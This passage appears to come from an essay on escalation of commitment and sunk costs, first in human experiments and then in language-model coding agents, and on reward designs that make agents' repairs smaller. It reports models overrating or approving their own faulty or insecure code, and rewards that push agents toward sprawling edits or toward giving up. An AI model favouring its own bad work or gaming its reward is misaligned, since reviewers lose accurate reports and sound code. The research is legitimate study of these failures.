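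Białek and colleagues had 365 participants, one and a half times as many as Staw, and found no such interaction. People gave more to divisions that were doing well, and it made no difference who had chosen them. However, Staw had asked the participants who chose a division to write a short justification, and Białek's team dropped this step because writing might also improve people's memory of the facts. Dropping it could have weakened the effect, since people who have written down their reasons may have more to defend. A developer who has argued for a design in front of colleagues is probably more like Staw's participants than Białek's.

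Other attempts have also had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986) tested only people whose own choice had failed, and they either cut its funding or split the money about evenly. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 students, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation but neither was necessary. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. The effect of responsibility may well be real, but it is too unreliable to justify assuming that an engineer who wants to keep a change is defending their ego.

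### The half-built plane

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can get back. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) defines the sunk cost effect as a greater tendency to continue something after investing in it. Unlike Staw, Arkes and Blumer varied the investment. In one questionnaire, an airline is developing a plane that radar can't detect when a rival starts selling one that is faster and much cheaper to run. Students had to decide whether the airline should still spend its research money on its own plane.

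| Situation | In favour of spending |
|---|---|
| You run the airline, and a $10 million project is 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| You run the airline, and a new project would cost $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| You run the airline, and a new project would cost $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Another company's $10 million project is 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Another company's new project would cost $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

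Arkes and Blumer added the $10 million version because students might have expected a plane that cost only $1 million to be inferior. They got the same answers as before and concluded that the sunk cost made the difference. But the comparison still isn't quite fair, because $1 million buys the completion of a $10 million plane only in the unfinished project. Some of the 85% may have been responding to the low remaining cost rather than to the money already spent.

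In a further questionnaire, students gave the nearly finished plane a 41% chance of financial success and the new one 34%. Someone who believed the 41% estimate would be right to spend the last $1 million if success brought in more than about $2.4 million ($1 million / 0.41), a small sum for a $10 million project. The estimate looks optimistic, given the rival's better plane, but Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or deciding to continue made them optimistic.

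They also ran an experiment with real money at the Ohio University theatre, randomly charging season-ticket buyers the full $15 or giving them a discount of $2 or $7. The researchers excluded six people who had bought tickets as couples, which left 54. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The effect of a sunk cost may therefore fade, but with fewer than twenty people in each group, it is hard to be sure there was an effect.

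In a third experiment, students imagined they had mistakenly booked two ski trips for the same weekend, one to Michigan for $100 and one to Wisconsin for $50. They expected to enjoy Wisconsin more and couldn't get a refund for either. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer regard this as one of their purest cases. Yet when they changed the story so that the trip was a radio prize and the student had paid nothing, 44 of 86 still chose Michigan, almost the same share. They took this as weak evidence on whether personal involvement matters. It also suggests to me that many students chose the $100 trip because it was worth more, since in the second story they had spent nothing.

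### Small effects in larger studies

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, make a related criticism of the theatre experiment. People may take a higher price as a sign that the plays are better, which would give those who paid more a reason to attend. Their preregistered study avoids this problem. They sold 1,806 people a ticket to a paid task, counting zeros in a sequence, after telling them that the price would be set at random to $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, so the price carried no information about the task. Participants could stop whenever they liked.

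Participants played for 13.8 minutes on average. A $2 increase in the price added 1.1 minutes, or 0.09 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between players. The one-sided *p*-value was 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but it fell to 0.027 among participants who correctly remembered details such as the price they had paid.

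The researchers then tested the idea on YouTube by changing how long people had to wait before skipping an advert. Longer waits did not make people watch the videos for longer overall, and more people left before the video began. Requiring more time or effort up front can drive people away before they have invested it.

These experiments measure how much people use something after paying for it. They did not make anyone responsible for a failing plan, so the 0.09 can't be taken as the size of Staw's effect. Stronger signs of persistence appear when people have worked for what they must give up. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants earn a lottery ticket by doing a task, then offered to exchange it for a plainly better one. Most participants switched, but 23% kept the worse ticket even though the exchange was free. People's tendency to value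 things more once they own them accounted for only about a third of the effect.

### Five reasons people continue

People can stick with a bad plan for several motives, and each suggests a different remedy. For instance, what to expect when somebody new takes over depends on the motive.

| Motive | Why the person continues | Would a newcomer feel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Stopping means admitting to a bad choice | No, since the choice was someone else's |
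| Dislike of waste | Stopping makes the earlier spending look wasted | Possibly |
| Loss framing | Stopping makes a loss certain, and continuing might recover it | Only if the newcomer sees the loss as their own |
| Nearness to completion | Little seems to be left to do | Yes |
| Fear of blame | Other people will see that the plan failed | Less than the person who chose it |

Arkes and Blumer's preferred explanation is that people dislike waste. They tested it with a story about two identical frozen dinners. The participant bought one for $3 and the other for $5, has heated both, and can eat only one. Most of the 89 students had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 dinner. Since the dinners are identical, throwing away the more expensive one presumably just feels more wasteful. In another story, a printing company can buy a bankrupt rival's excellent press for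 $10,000. Among students told that the company had just bought new delivery trucks, 77% would buy the press, compared with 53% of those told that it had just bought a new press of its own.

*Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of later work by Arkes, reproduced the results of two of three studies. In one of these, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason. People can also dislike wasting what others have invested. Białek and colleagues mention a finding that people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it.

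Loss framing comes from prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses. It holds that each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer use the example of a football match on the day of a blizzard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing *x* dollars feels like −√*x*, that sitting through the blizzard is as bad as losing $16 (−4), and that the match is worth +4. Someone with a free ticket gets 4 − 4 = 0 by going and 0 by staying at home, so they don't mind which they do. Someone who paid $9 for the ticket compares

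staying at home: −√9 = −3

going: 4 − √(9 + 16) = −1.

This person goes because the misery of the blizzard feels smaller when it comes on top of a loss. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has already lost an afternoon to a broken change may not much mind losing another hour.

Nearness to completion is hard to separate from sunk cost, since a project that has used up most of its budget is usually also closer to the end. The results that bear most directly on reverting come from *Doubling-Back Aversion*. In four studies with 2,524 American adults, people were reluctant to take a more efficient route to a goal if it meant undoing progress, both when walking through a virtual world and when working on tasks. Deleting progress and having a larger share of the task still to do each put people off, and a revert involves both. A developer who is four fifths of the way through a change may therefore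 avoid starting again even when that would be quicker.

Fear of blame is a plausible reason to persist even without experimental evidence, given how Visser's colleagues reacted to a rollback. Unlike self-justification, it depends on other people finding out. Avoiding blame can even be a rational goal for an individual, although users suffer the consequences.

Sleesman and colleagues published the leading meta-analysis of escalation in 2012. Gwern's critical essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* concludes from it that escalation is several behaviours with different causes, including protecting one's image and lacking information or alternatives. Some of these causes are more reasonable than others, and no single correction, such as reminding people to ignore sunk costs, would address them all.

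### When persisting is reasonable

Gwern mainly objects that the standard argument against sunk costs holds only in a simplified world. If one option will return $10 and another $6, sticking with the $6 option because of an earlier choice is plainly a mistake. In practice, people don't know the returns, changing course takes resources, and earlier work alters what the options are worth. Someone who overestimated new projects and always switched to whichever looked most promising would never finish anything.

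Past effort can also provide information. Suppose an engineer knows that a bug is in one of ten files, each equally likely, and each takes ten minutes to search. At the start, the search will take 55 minutes on average. After seven files without success, the engineer has spent 70 minutes but can expect to finish in another 20, so continuing makes more sense than it did at the start. Gwern quotes an argument by McAfee and colleagues that the amount already invested is irrelevant only if the chance of success at each moment never changes.

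The same information can count against continuing. If the engineer had thought there was only a 50% chance that the bug was in these ten files, finding nothing in seven of them would reduce that chance to 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. Whether a failed attempt is encouraging depends on whether it rules out one of a limited number of possibilities or casts doubt on the whole approach. An engineer who has tried three corrections to a change should ask which of these has happened, and can't judge that from the time spent.

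Researchers can separate past investment from future value in animal experiments. Gwern describes a study in which some mother mice had raised eight pups until a few hours before the test, when the researchers removed four. These mothers defended their remaining pups no more fiercely than mothers who had only ever had four, although they should have if they were responding to past effort. Mothers that still had eight pups defended them more, which fits a response to what they stood to lose.

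Gwern accepts that sunk costs are probably a problem in large organisations, but doubts that individual psychology is the cause. Britain and France kept paying for Concorde, their supersonic passenger jet, although the British government privately regarded it as a commercial disaster. Political and legal obstacles made it almost impossible for either country to pull out. Many of the politicians and officials involved also had an interest in continuing, so doing so was not necessarily a mistake from their point of view. The same could be true of a team that keeps a faulty release because rolling it back would delay everyone else's work and annoy a vice president.

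I think the sceptics are right about much of this, but they don't explain everything. Uncertainty can't excuse keeping a plainly worse lottery ticket, and avoiding a route because it involves doubling back doesn't help a person learn anything. For an engineer with a broken change, the useful test is to ask what a newcomer would do if they knew everything the engineer has learned but had written none of the code.

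### What helps people stop

Knowing about the sunk cost effect doesn't seem to help much. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to students in an economics class that had covered sunk costs that term, and 20 of 61 chose the more expensive trip, as did 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. The radio-prize version suggests that part of that choice reflects something other than sunk cost, so the question may also have been a poor test of the teaching. Changing how people make the decision is probably more promising than explaining the error to them.

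One way to reduce commitment to a failing decision is to set limits in advance. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several techniques for reducing such commitment, including setting minimum targets that would require a change of plan if the project missed them. The advantage is that people choose the limit before they have anything to defend and before they have had time to become more optimistic about success. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, similarly sets its rule for undoing a repair before the repair begins. A limit does little if the people it is meant to stop can change it. Google Home had a quota, but the team could ask for more each time the devices reached it.

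Simonson and Staw also tested judging people by how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. People who can defend a sensible decision that went wrong have less need to rescue it. Google's blame-free rollback rule applies the same idea. But the experimental support is weak. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a 2021 replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues that followed the original materials closely but did not find the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger version of the treatment. Google's rule has other benefits, so the case for it doesn't depend on this result.

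The remaining technique is to have a different person make the second decision. Software projects do this whenever a maintainer reverts somebody else's commit, as Torvalds did before the 2019 Linux release. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation instead of a classroom and found conditional support for it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on changing who is responsible, which had a mixed outcome. Part of the reason may be that a newcomer can still dislike wasting a colleague's work, as in the bland cake example. A newcomer also knows less about the problem, which is a disadvantage if the first engineer has already searched seven of the ten files.

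People may also resist efforts to make them give up failing decisions. Gwern cites a study of a bank that tried to stop its loan officers from standing by bad loans. Some officers found ways around the policy, although the results still seem to have improved overall. An engineer who expects to lose control of a project after reporting a fault has a similar reason to delay the report and try another fix first.

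## Whether language models persist for the same reasons

Language models learn from text written by people, so they could have picked up either people's habit of standing by failing decisions or the textbook advice against it. Experiments so far have had mixed results. Most of them put a model through a short business exercise, which has little in common with a coding agent's situation after its change breaks other code.

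### Staw's exercise with a language model

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials in four studies, all with one OpenAI model, o4-mini. The first study, of 2,000 trials, repeats Staw's investment exercise with the model as the participant. Of the final $20 million, it gave the first-chosen division these amounts on average:

| Who made the first choice | Division failed | Division succeeded |
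|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

Staw found that people gave more money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves, which would make the interaction between choice and failure positive. For the model, the interaction is (4.65 − 5.18) − (14.41 − 14.19), or −0.75. The model gave a failing division slightly less when it had chosen the division itself.

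However, only the prompts in which the model had made the first choice included a warning that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. That warning may have made the model more careful, so responsibility alone may not explain the −0.75. In both groups, the model gave a failing division only about a quarter of the money.

In the second study, also of 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice president who had made the first decision. It never supported reinvesting in a failing division. But it supported leaving a failing division in only 12.6% of trials, and a successful one in 85.8%. This advice is strange because the model had earlier given successful divisions most of its money. Something may have gone wrong in the labelling or scoring, so the evidence that single decision-makers escalate little comes mainly from the first study.

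### Agreeing peers and a vice president with stock options

In the third study, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding what to do about a failing division. They escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%) when they were peers, but in 115 of 249 (46.2%) when one was a vice president who made the decision and the other only advised.

If this is right, agents that review each other's work as equals could make each other more likely to stick with a failing choice. But no agent did the same task alone with the same scoring, so even the 46.2% figure has no baseline. The agents were responsible for the failing choice in every trial, so the study can't show whether peers would have treated a predecessor's choice differently. Two agents that tend to agree with whatever one of them proposes first could produce the same result without being committed to the earlier decision.

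The reported averages are also inconsistent. The share of money going to one of the divisions is 0.462 under the hierarchy and 0.992 among peers, which would average about 0.73, but the overall figure is 0.487. The first two numbers are identical to the escalation rates, so the table probably contains a mistake. The experiment is worth repeating because the 99.2% is a poor basis for designing a team of agents.

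The fourth study put the model under several pressures at once. In 2,000 trials, it played a vice president who had championed one division for more than twenty years. The division was declining while its rival grew. The character had stock options that depended on the declining division, was getting divorced, was paying a child's college tuition and was at risk of losing the job. On average, the model gave the declining division 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and in 97.45% of trials it gave at least 60%.

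The prompt alone could produce this result. The character gains financially from supporting the declining division, so a model that plays the character well has a reason to fund it. The researchers also asked the model to decide as a leader confronting sunk costs and thinking about reputation and legacy, which nearly describes the behaviour they were testing. They compared the result with an even split and did not test a version in which the character lacked these ties. A better control would keep the twenty years of support but move the stock options to the growing division. If the model then gave more money to that division, it would be playing a self-interested executive.

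The difference from the first study is still large, since the model there gave failing divisions about 25% of the money. A prompt can lead a model to favour a failing course of action. Barkett and colleagues warn that organisations may create similar conditions when they give models detailed professional identities.

### A sunk cost test that came out at zero

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for the sunk cost effect by comparing how often a model chose to continue when the prompt did or didn't mention earlier investment. In people, mentioning it makes a difference of about 35 percentage points. Bose tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B in twelve conditions, which varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the story was the textbook one or an invented one, and whether the model had an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none. With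 160 responses per condition, the effect was exactly zero in nine conditions and no larger than 1.9 points in the other three.

However, the stories made the question easy by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A model that accepts those statements will give the same answer with or without the earlier investment. Arkes and Blumer's students had more room for error because they had to judge for themselves whether the unfinished plane would succeed. Bose's result therefore shows that one model can ignore past spending when the prompt already states the project's prospects. Bose also cites Pagliaro's study of eight models, which found weak or negligible sunk cost effects, so the result is probably not unique to gpt-oss-120B.

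Models' training data also includes accounts of the classic experiments, which makes their answers harder to interpret. Bose repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which the other participants all give the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never went along with them when the task was unlabelled, but it did in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment, sometimes after stating the right answer. The model may have recognised the experiment and reproduced its famous result, though Bose notes that the name could also have worked as an instruction to conform.

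Naming the experiment made no difference to the sunk-cost results. But a model can identify a sunk-cost question without the name, and the textbook answer is to ignore sunk costs. Barkett and colleagues' first study is also easy to identify, because it keeps Staw's two divisions and sets the decisions in 1967 and 1972. A model could pass both tests by repeating textbook advice and still fail to apply that advice when working on its own date parser.

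Neither group tested an agent that was many steps into a task and had its own faulty change in its context. The models had done no work to lose. Their investment was a sentence in a story or a single earlier answer, and they had no option to revert.

### Ten searches down a dead end

Agents that carry on for too long are easy to find. *The Autonomous Sunk-Cost Fallacy* (2026) reports that, of 13 models that developed machine-learning systems without supervision, the frontier and general-purpose ones kept going after their results had stopped improving. But an agent may do this because it is bad at recognising when to stop. To test for a sunk cost effect, researchers have to vary what the agent has already invested and keep everything else the same.

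Xiao and Yu (2026) come closest to this in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They gave agents questions about invented people and places, with a search tool and 19 to 29 short documents. One question was which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. The correct answer is a laboratory, which agents can find through the curator's delegation and biography. Another route, through the event's organising committee, leads to an unrelated company.

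Before an agent started, the researchers filled its history with ten searches along the wrong route. In comparison runs, the history instead held ten searches of irrelevant documents, with the same layout and almost the same length. They checked whether the agent ever switched to the productive route. The wrong-route history reduced switching in eight of the nine models tested. The drop was 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next and between 3.6 and 17.4 points for the other seven, including 15.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 5.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the two histories were about equally long, a long context can't be the only reason the agents stayed on the wrong route.

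Xiao and Yu also presented the same dead-end steps as notes, and told the agent either that it had done the work itself or that a previous assistant had. They detected no difference in any of ten models, and for eight they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Qwen3-Next, the model that the dead end affected most, appeared to switch slightly less when the work was somebody else's, which is the opposite of what self-justification predicts, although this difference could be chance.

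These agents seem to get stuck on a failing path, but not because they were told it was theirs. The large effect in Qwen3-Next also shouldn't be taken as typical of agents. In a further experiment, the agents did the work themselves while the researchers steered their first five searches towards the dead end. Among agents that then made a normal search, most models switched in roughly 80% or more of cases. Opus 5 nearly always made a normal search and then switched in 85.4% of runs.

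The tasks are still quite different from repairing code. A dead end in a search doesn't break anything, and the agent only has to change its next query to change direction, whereas an agent that reverts a code change has to remove its own work.

### When the model really wrote the code

Telling a model that it wrote something may do little to make it treat the work as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. Telling the models that they had written the work barely changed their ratings. Where the code appeared in the conversation mattered much more. Models rated the same code more favourably when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. The difference was largest when the model had written the code itself, and it often disappeared when another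 model had written it.

The bias mostly raised the ratings of bad code. When a model rated its own patches in a new conversation, it scored a patch that passed its tests above one that failed 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it rated each patch in the same turn in which it had written it. The model could recognise its bad patches in a new conversation, so a lack of skill doesn't fully explain the drop. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared in their own turn. Letting one model reason for longer did not consistently help.

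Khullar and colleagues' finding is the best evidence so far that something like commitment could affect a coding agent. It also weakens Xiao and Yu's null result, because their author swap relied on telling the model who the author was. The escalation test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) also relies on a statement. It attributes a bad past decision either to the model or to someone else and measures how strongly the model intends to change it. But Khullar and colleagues measured ratings and approvals, and an agent that overrates its patch may still revert it when tests fail.

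A model can also overlook its own errors for reasons unrelated to defending them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. If *P*<sub>own</sub> and *P*<sub>user</sub> are the shares of cases in which the model still reached the right answer, the blind spot is

1 − *P*<sub>own</sub>/*P*<sub>user</sub>.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning. Tsui traces it to training examples, which rarely show someone correcting their own mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. One word would be unlikely to have that much effect on a person protecting a decision out of pride.

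In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) got a similar result by copying a wrong claim from the model's reasoning into a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. In 10 of 12 settings, at least one of these sources made the model significantly more likely to name and reject the claim. But its final answers did not improve, because it had often already worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. Researchers studying coding agents should therefore look at what happens to the files as well as whether the agent admits a mistake.

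### Five rival explanations of extension

For an agent, escalation of commitment would mean building on its own faulty change more readily than on the same change made by someone else, given the same knowledge and options. At least five other explanations would also lead agents to build on faulty changes often. Each predicts a different result from an experiment that changes only one factor.

| Explanation | What to change | Result if the explanation is right | Result if agents escalate |
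|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards finishing | Tell agents that a revert with an honest report counts as success | Agents extend less, whoever wrote the change | Agents still favour their own changes |
| Errors in the context lead to more errors | Remove the failed attempts, but keep the files, the facts and a note of who made the change | Agents extend less and make fewer unrelated mistakes | Agents extend about as often |
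| The old code is out of view | Show the old version beside the new one | Reverts rise for changes by any author | Agents still favour their own changes |
| Undoing is difficult | Add a command that undoes one change | Agents use it equally for changes by any author | Agents use it less on their own changes |
| Extension really is cheaper | Increase the number of callers to rewrite | Agents switch to reverting at the same number for any author | Agents rewrite more callers to save their own changes |

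Language models may persist because their training rewards finishing and counts a revert as failure. An agent trained this way would extend a stranger's faulty parser as readily as its own. The agents in ImpasseBench fit this explanation, since many of them kept working on obstacles they hadn't caused and stopped sooner when they had a tool for handing off the task. This evidence isn't decisive, because an acceptable way out can also help people give up a decision they are defending.

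**Errors in the context.** In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, and put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem. The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Removing the earlier turns helped. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect, so the effect may matter less for current coding agents, most of which reason.

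Some later evidence also counts against the simple rule that errors lead to more errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents which had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. A record of a mistake and its repair may therefore be useful, but agents that recover once may also just have easier tasks.

Tests of this explanation can mislead if they remove an error from an agent's context but not from the task itself. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had entered a wrong value in a planning task, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the original record or an edited one. The models got 50% of the next entries right with the original record, but 44% when the record showed the correct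 value and the wrong one was still in the task. Deleting a failed edit from a coding agent's context while leaving it in the code could also hurt its performance, which would wrongly suggest that errors in the context don't matter.

An error can also persist through the files alone, without the earlier session in the agent's context. In SWE-Maintain, agents in new sessions copied their own earlier mistakes with no memory of having made them, so they could hardly have been defending a past decision.

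**Old code out of view.** After an agent edits the parser, its files contain only the new version, and the old one may be thousands of lines back in its context or available only through Git. Continuing from the new code takes less effort than retrieving the old. The dead ends in Xiao and Yu's study fit this explanation, because the names in the ten prefilled searches gave the agent obvious next queries, no matter who had supposedly run those searches.

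Pakhomov and colleagues provide more direct support. When a truthful note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, 66% of entries were correct, compared with 51% when the note had no useful content. In separate runs, giving only the correct value produced most of the same gain, whereas saying only that the entry was wrong had no clear effect. For a broken parser, the equivalent of giving the correct value would be to print the old function next to the failing tests. However, most of the improvement was at the entry the note mentioned, and these models were continuing work that other models had begun.

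An agent may build on a bad change because its tools don't let it revert. Zhong and colleagues' agent could restore snapshots, and it usually did so to undo damage from someone else's script. Repeating the same tasks with damage from the agent's own edits would show whether it reverts its own work as readily. Coding agents usually have Git, so this explanation is stronger for databases and online services than for code.

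An agent that builds on its change may be judging correctly, since rewriting one caller sometimes takes less work than finding another way to speed up the parser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents rewrite up to three callers to save another author's change before they revert it, and up to five to save their own. The difference of two callers would measure their attachment to their own work. If the limit were three in both cases, there would be no sign of escalation, even if agents built on most of their changes, though three could still be the wrong limit.

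### Swapping the author of a faulty change

Testing several of these predictions requires comparing how an agent treats its own change with how it treats the same change by another author. Xiao and Yu tried this with searches, and Khullar and colleagues tried it with ratings of code. Neither experiment let the agent revert, and no published study seems to have offered that option.

Presenting the faulty parser as a colleague's work, the obvious method, changes several things at once. The agent may hesitate to undo the change because it belongs to someone else, which would hide any attachment the agent has to its own work. It would also lack the original author's knowledge of why the parser changed. And if the change appears in a user's message, Tsui's results suggest that the model will examine it more critically for that reason alone.

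It would be better to let two models continue each other's runs. Models A and B each work until they break something, and the researchers save both the files and the full context. Each model then continues from its own saved runs and from the other's, with the earlier steps in the same format. If *E*<sub>AB</sub> is the share of B's faulty changes that A extends, the preference for one's own changes is

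(*E*<sub>AA</sub> + *E*<sub>BB</sub> − *E*<sub>AB</sub> − *E*<sub>BA</sub>)/2.

This cancels out each model's general tendency to extend changes, because one of its rates is added and the other is subtracted. It also cancels out differences between the two sets of errors. For example, if A extends 60% of its own faulty changes and 50% of B's, while B extends 40% of its own and 45% of A's, the result is (60 + 40 − 50 − 45)/2, or 2.5 percentage points. About 200 runs for each of the four pairings of model and error source would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 10 points.

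Even a clear preference could have a cause other than sunk cost, because a model may find reasoning in its own style easier to follow and therefore more convincing. Researchers could check this by also varying how many steps the agent worked on the change before it failed, while keeping the final faulty code the same and adding neutral steps so that the context is equally long. If the model merely finds its own style convincing, it should extend the change about equally often after five steps of work and after fifty, whereas a sunk cost effect should make it extend the change more often after fifty.

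## Training and constraining agents to recover with a small footprint

If coding agents build on their mistakes because training rewards them for finishing, designers can change the reward. They can also change the agent's tools without retraining the model, for example so that they restore the old code after a set number of failed repairs. There is good evidence that training can make repairs smaller, but nearly all of it concerns single functions that somebody else broke.

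### What a reward for passing tests leaves out

Suppose the agent finds that its fast date parser breaks three callers because it returns numbers instead of date objects. It can restore the old parser and look for a speedup that still returns date objects, which leaves one file changed, or keep the new parser and rewrite the callers, which leaves four. If the reward is 1 when all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, training gives the agent no reason to prefer either repair when both work equally often. If rewriting the callers works 90% of the time and starting again works 80% of the time, training makes the agent more likely to rewrite the callers, however many files that takes.

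A footprint penalty makes the extra files matter:

reward = *S* − *λF*.

*S* is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, *F* is the number of files the agent leaves changed, and *λ* is the penalty for each file. The penalty applies whether or not the tests pass. These are the average rewards with the invented success rates above:

| Choice | Files changed | Tests only | *λ* = 0.02 | *λ* = 0.1 | *λ* = 1 |
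|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revert and start again | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Rewrite the callers | 4 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 | −3.10 |
| Revert and give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting again becomes better than rewriting the callers once *λ* exceeds (0.9 − 0.8)/(4 − 1), or about 0.033. When *λ* exceeds 0.8, the agent does best by restoring the old parser and giving up, because the penalty for changing even one file is larger than the expected reward.

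A *λ* between 0.033 and 0.8 works for the parser but not for every task. Suppose another task requires changes to 20 files, and the agent has a 60% chance of completing it. Attempting it is worthwhile only if *λ* is below 0.6/20, or 0.03, which is too low to stop the agent from rewriting the parser's callers. An agent trained on both tasks with *λ* = 0.1 would learn not to attempt the large one.

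Designers can avoid this by penalizing only the files beyond those the task requires. With *λ* = 0.1, starting again on the parser then earns 0.8 on average, rewriting the callers earns 0.6, and the 20-file task is worth attempting. But setting this penalty requires knowing how many files the task needs, which is easy for researchers who planted the bug themselves but hard for almost everyone else.

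Developers can also reward an honest failure. If a successful repair earns 1 and a clean revert with an accurate report earns 0.3, the agent should stop whenever it expects to earn less than 0.3 by continuing. Under the tests-only reward, an agent with a 10% chance of making a sprawling repair work should try it, because stopping earns nothing. But rewarding honest failure may also lead the agent to give up on difficult tasks that it could have finished one time in four.

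### Training models to make smaller repairs

Rewarding a model only for passing tests can lead it to make larger edits. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair faulty programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing chips. When the reward depended only on correctness, the models' edits grew as training went on. The table shows how often one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, produced a repair that passed the tests, and how often its repair both passed the tests and edited no more than the reference fix.

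| Training | Python: passed | Python: passed with a small edit | Verilog: passed | Verilog: passed with a small edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward with an edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

With the edit penalty, an incorrect repair earns 0 and a correct one earns

1 − *βP*.

*P* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when a repair edits more lines than the other correct attempts at the same bug. The penalty applies only if a large enough share of the attempts at that bug is correct, so the model isn't pushed towards tiny edits before it can fix the bug. In the version in the table, the threshold was 80% and *β* was 0.05, so even the largest correct repair earned more than 0.95 and the model could never gain by giving up.

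With a larger penalty (*β* = 0.25), the share of Python repairs that passed fell from 91.2% to 88.8%. The 80% condition made little difference to the pass rate, which was still 90.7% when the small penalty applied to every correct repair. The Verilog result is probably inflated, because the training and test programs came from the same collection. Still, when a model was trained for correctness on Python, its pass rate on Verilog repairs fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, while the edit-penalized model's stayed stable.

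Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, used a harsher penalty. They damaged working Python functions in known ways, so they knew the smallest repair for each. In training, a failed repair earned −0.2 and a correct one earned

0.1 − *e*,

where *e* is the excess edit, roughly the share of the function that the model changed beyond the smallest repair. A correct repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore earned less than a failure, and a model that could repair a bug only by rewriting the function would have done better to leave it broken. This isn't a remote possibility. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, which Zhu and colleagues tested but did not train, had an average excess of 0.299 in its correct repairs.

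In practice, the penalty for large edits did not teach Qwen3-4B, the small model being trained, to give up. On kinds of damage it had not seen in training, it repaired 78.2% of the functions with an average excess of 0.050, compared with 73.5% and 0.189 when it was rewarded for correctness alone. However, every task could be solved with a small edit, so the penalty also helped guide the model to the solution. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about a version that rewarded only small edits, which did almost as well.

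The same researchers also trained the model to imitate the smallest repairs instead of learning from rewards. It repaired 93.2% of functions with familiar kinds of damage but only 45.8% with unfamiliar kinds, so it seems to have memorised the reversals. Its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%, while the model trained with rewards scored 33.2%.

Imitation can work better if the training emphasises what to keep. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared 1,535 faulty programs with their corrected versions and gave double weight to the parts of the corrected code that matched the faulty code. On real bugs in Java projects, this training raised the share of passing repairs by the model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 6.1% under ordinary imitation to 10.1%, and shortened its average edit from 93.5 characters to 80.7. The training also included other changes, which without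 the extra weight raised the pass rate to 8.3% but lengthened the average edit to 111.2 characters. With quadruple weight, the pass rate was 8.2% and the average edit was 106.9 characters. Yang and colleagues think this weight pushed the model too far towards copying.

Instructing a model to make small changes is simpler than training it to do so, but the results are uneven. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of leading models, asking them to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and slightly increased their success. In Yang and colleagues' tests, asking for a minimal change left the size of the average edit about the same. When Ke and colleagues added a similar request, GPT-4 made far more small repairs in Verilog, but its overall success fell from 69.5% to 56.0%.

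### Measuring an edit from the right version

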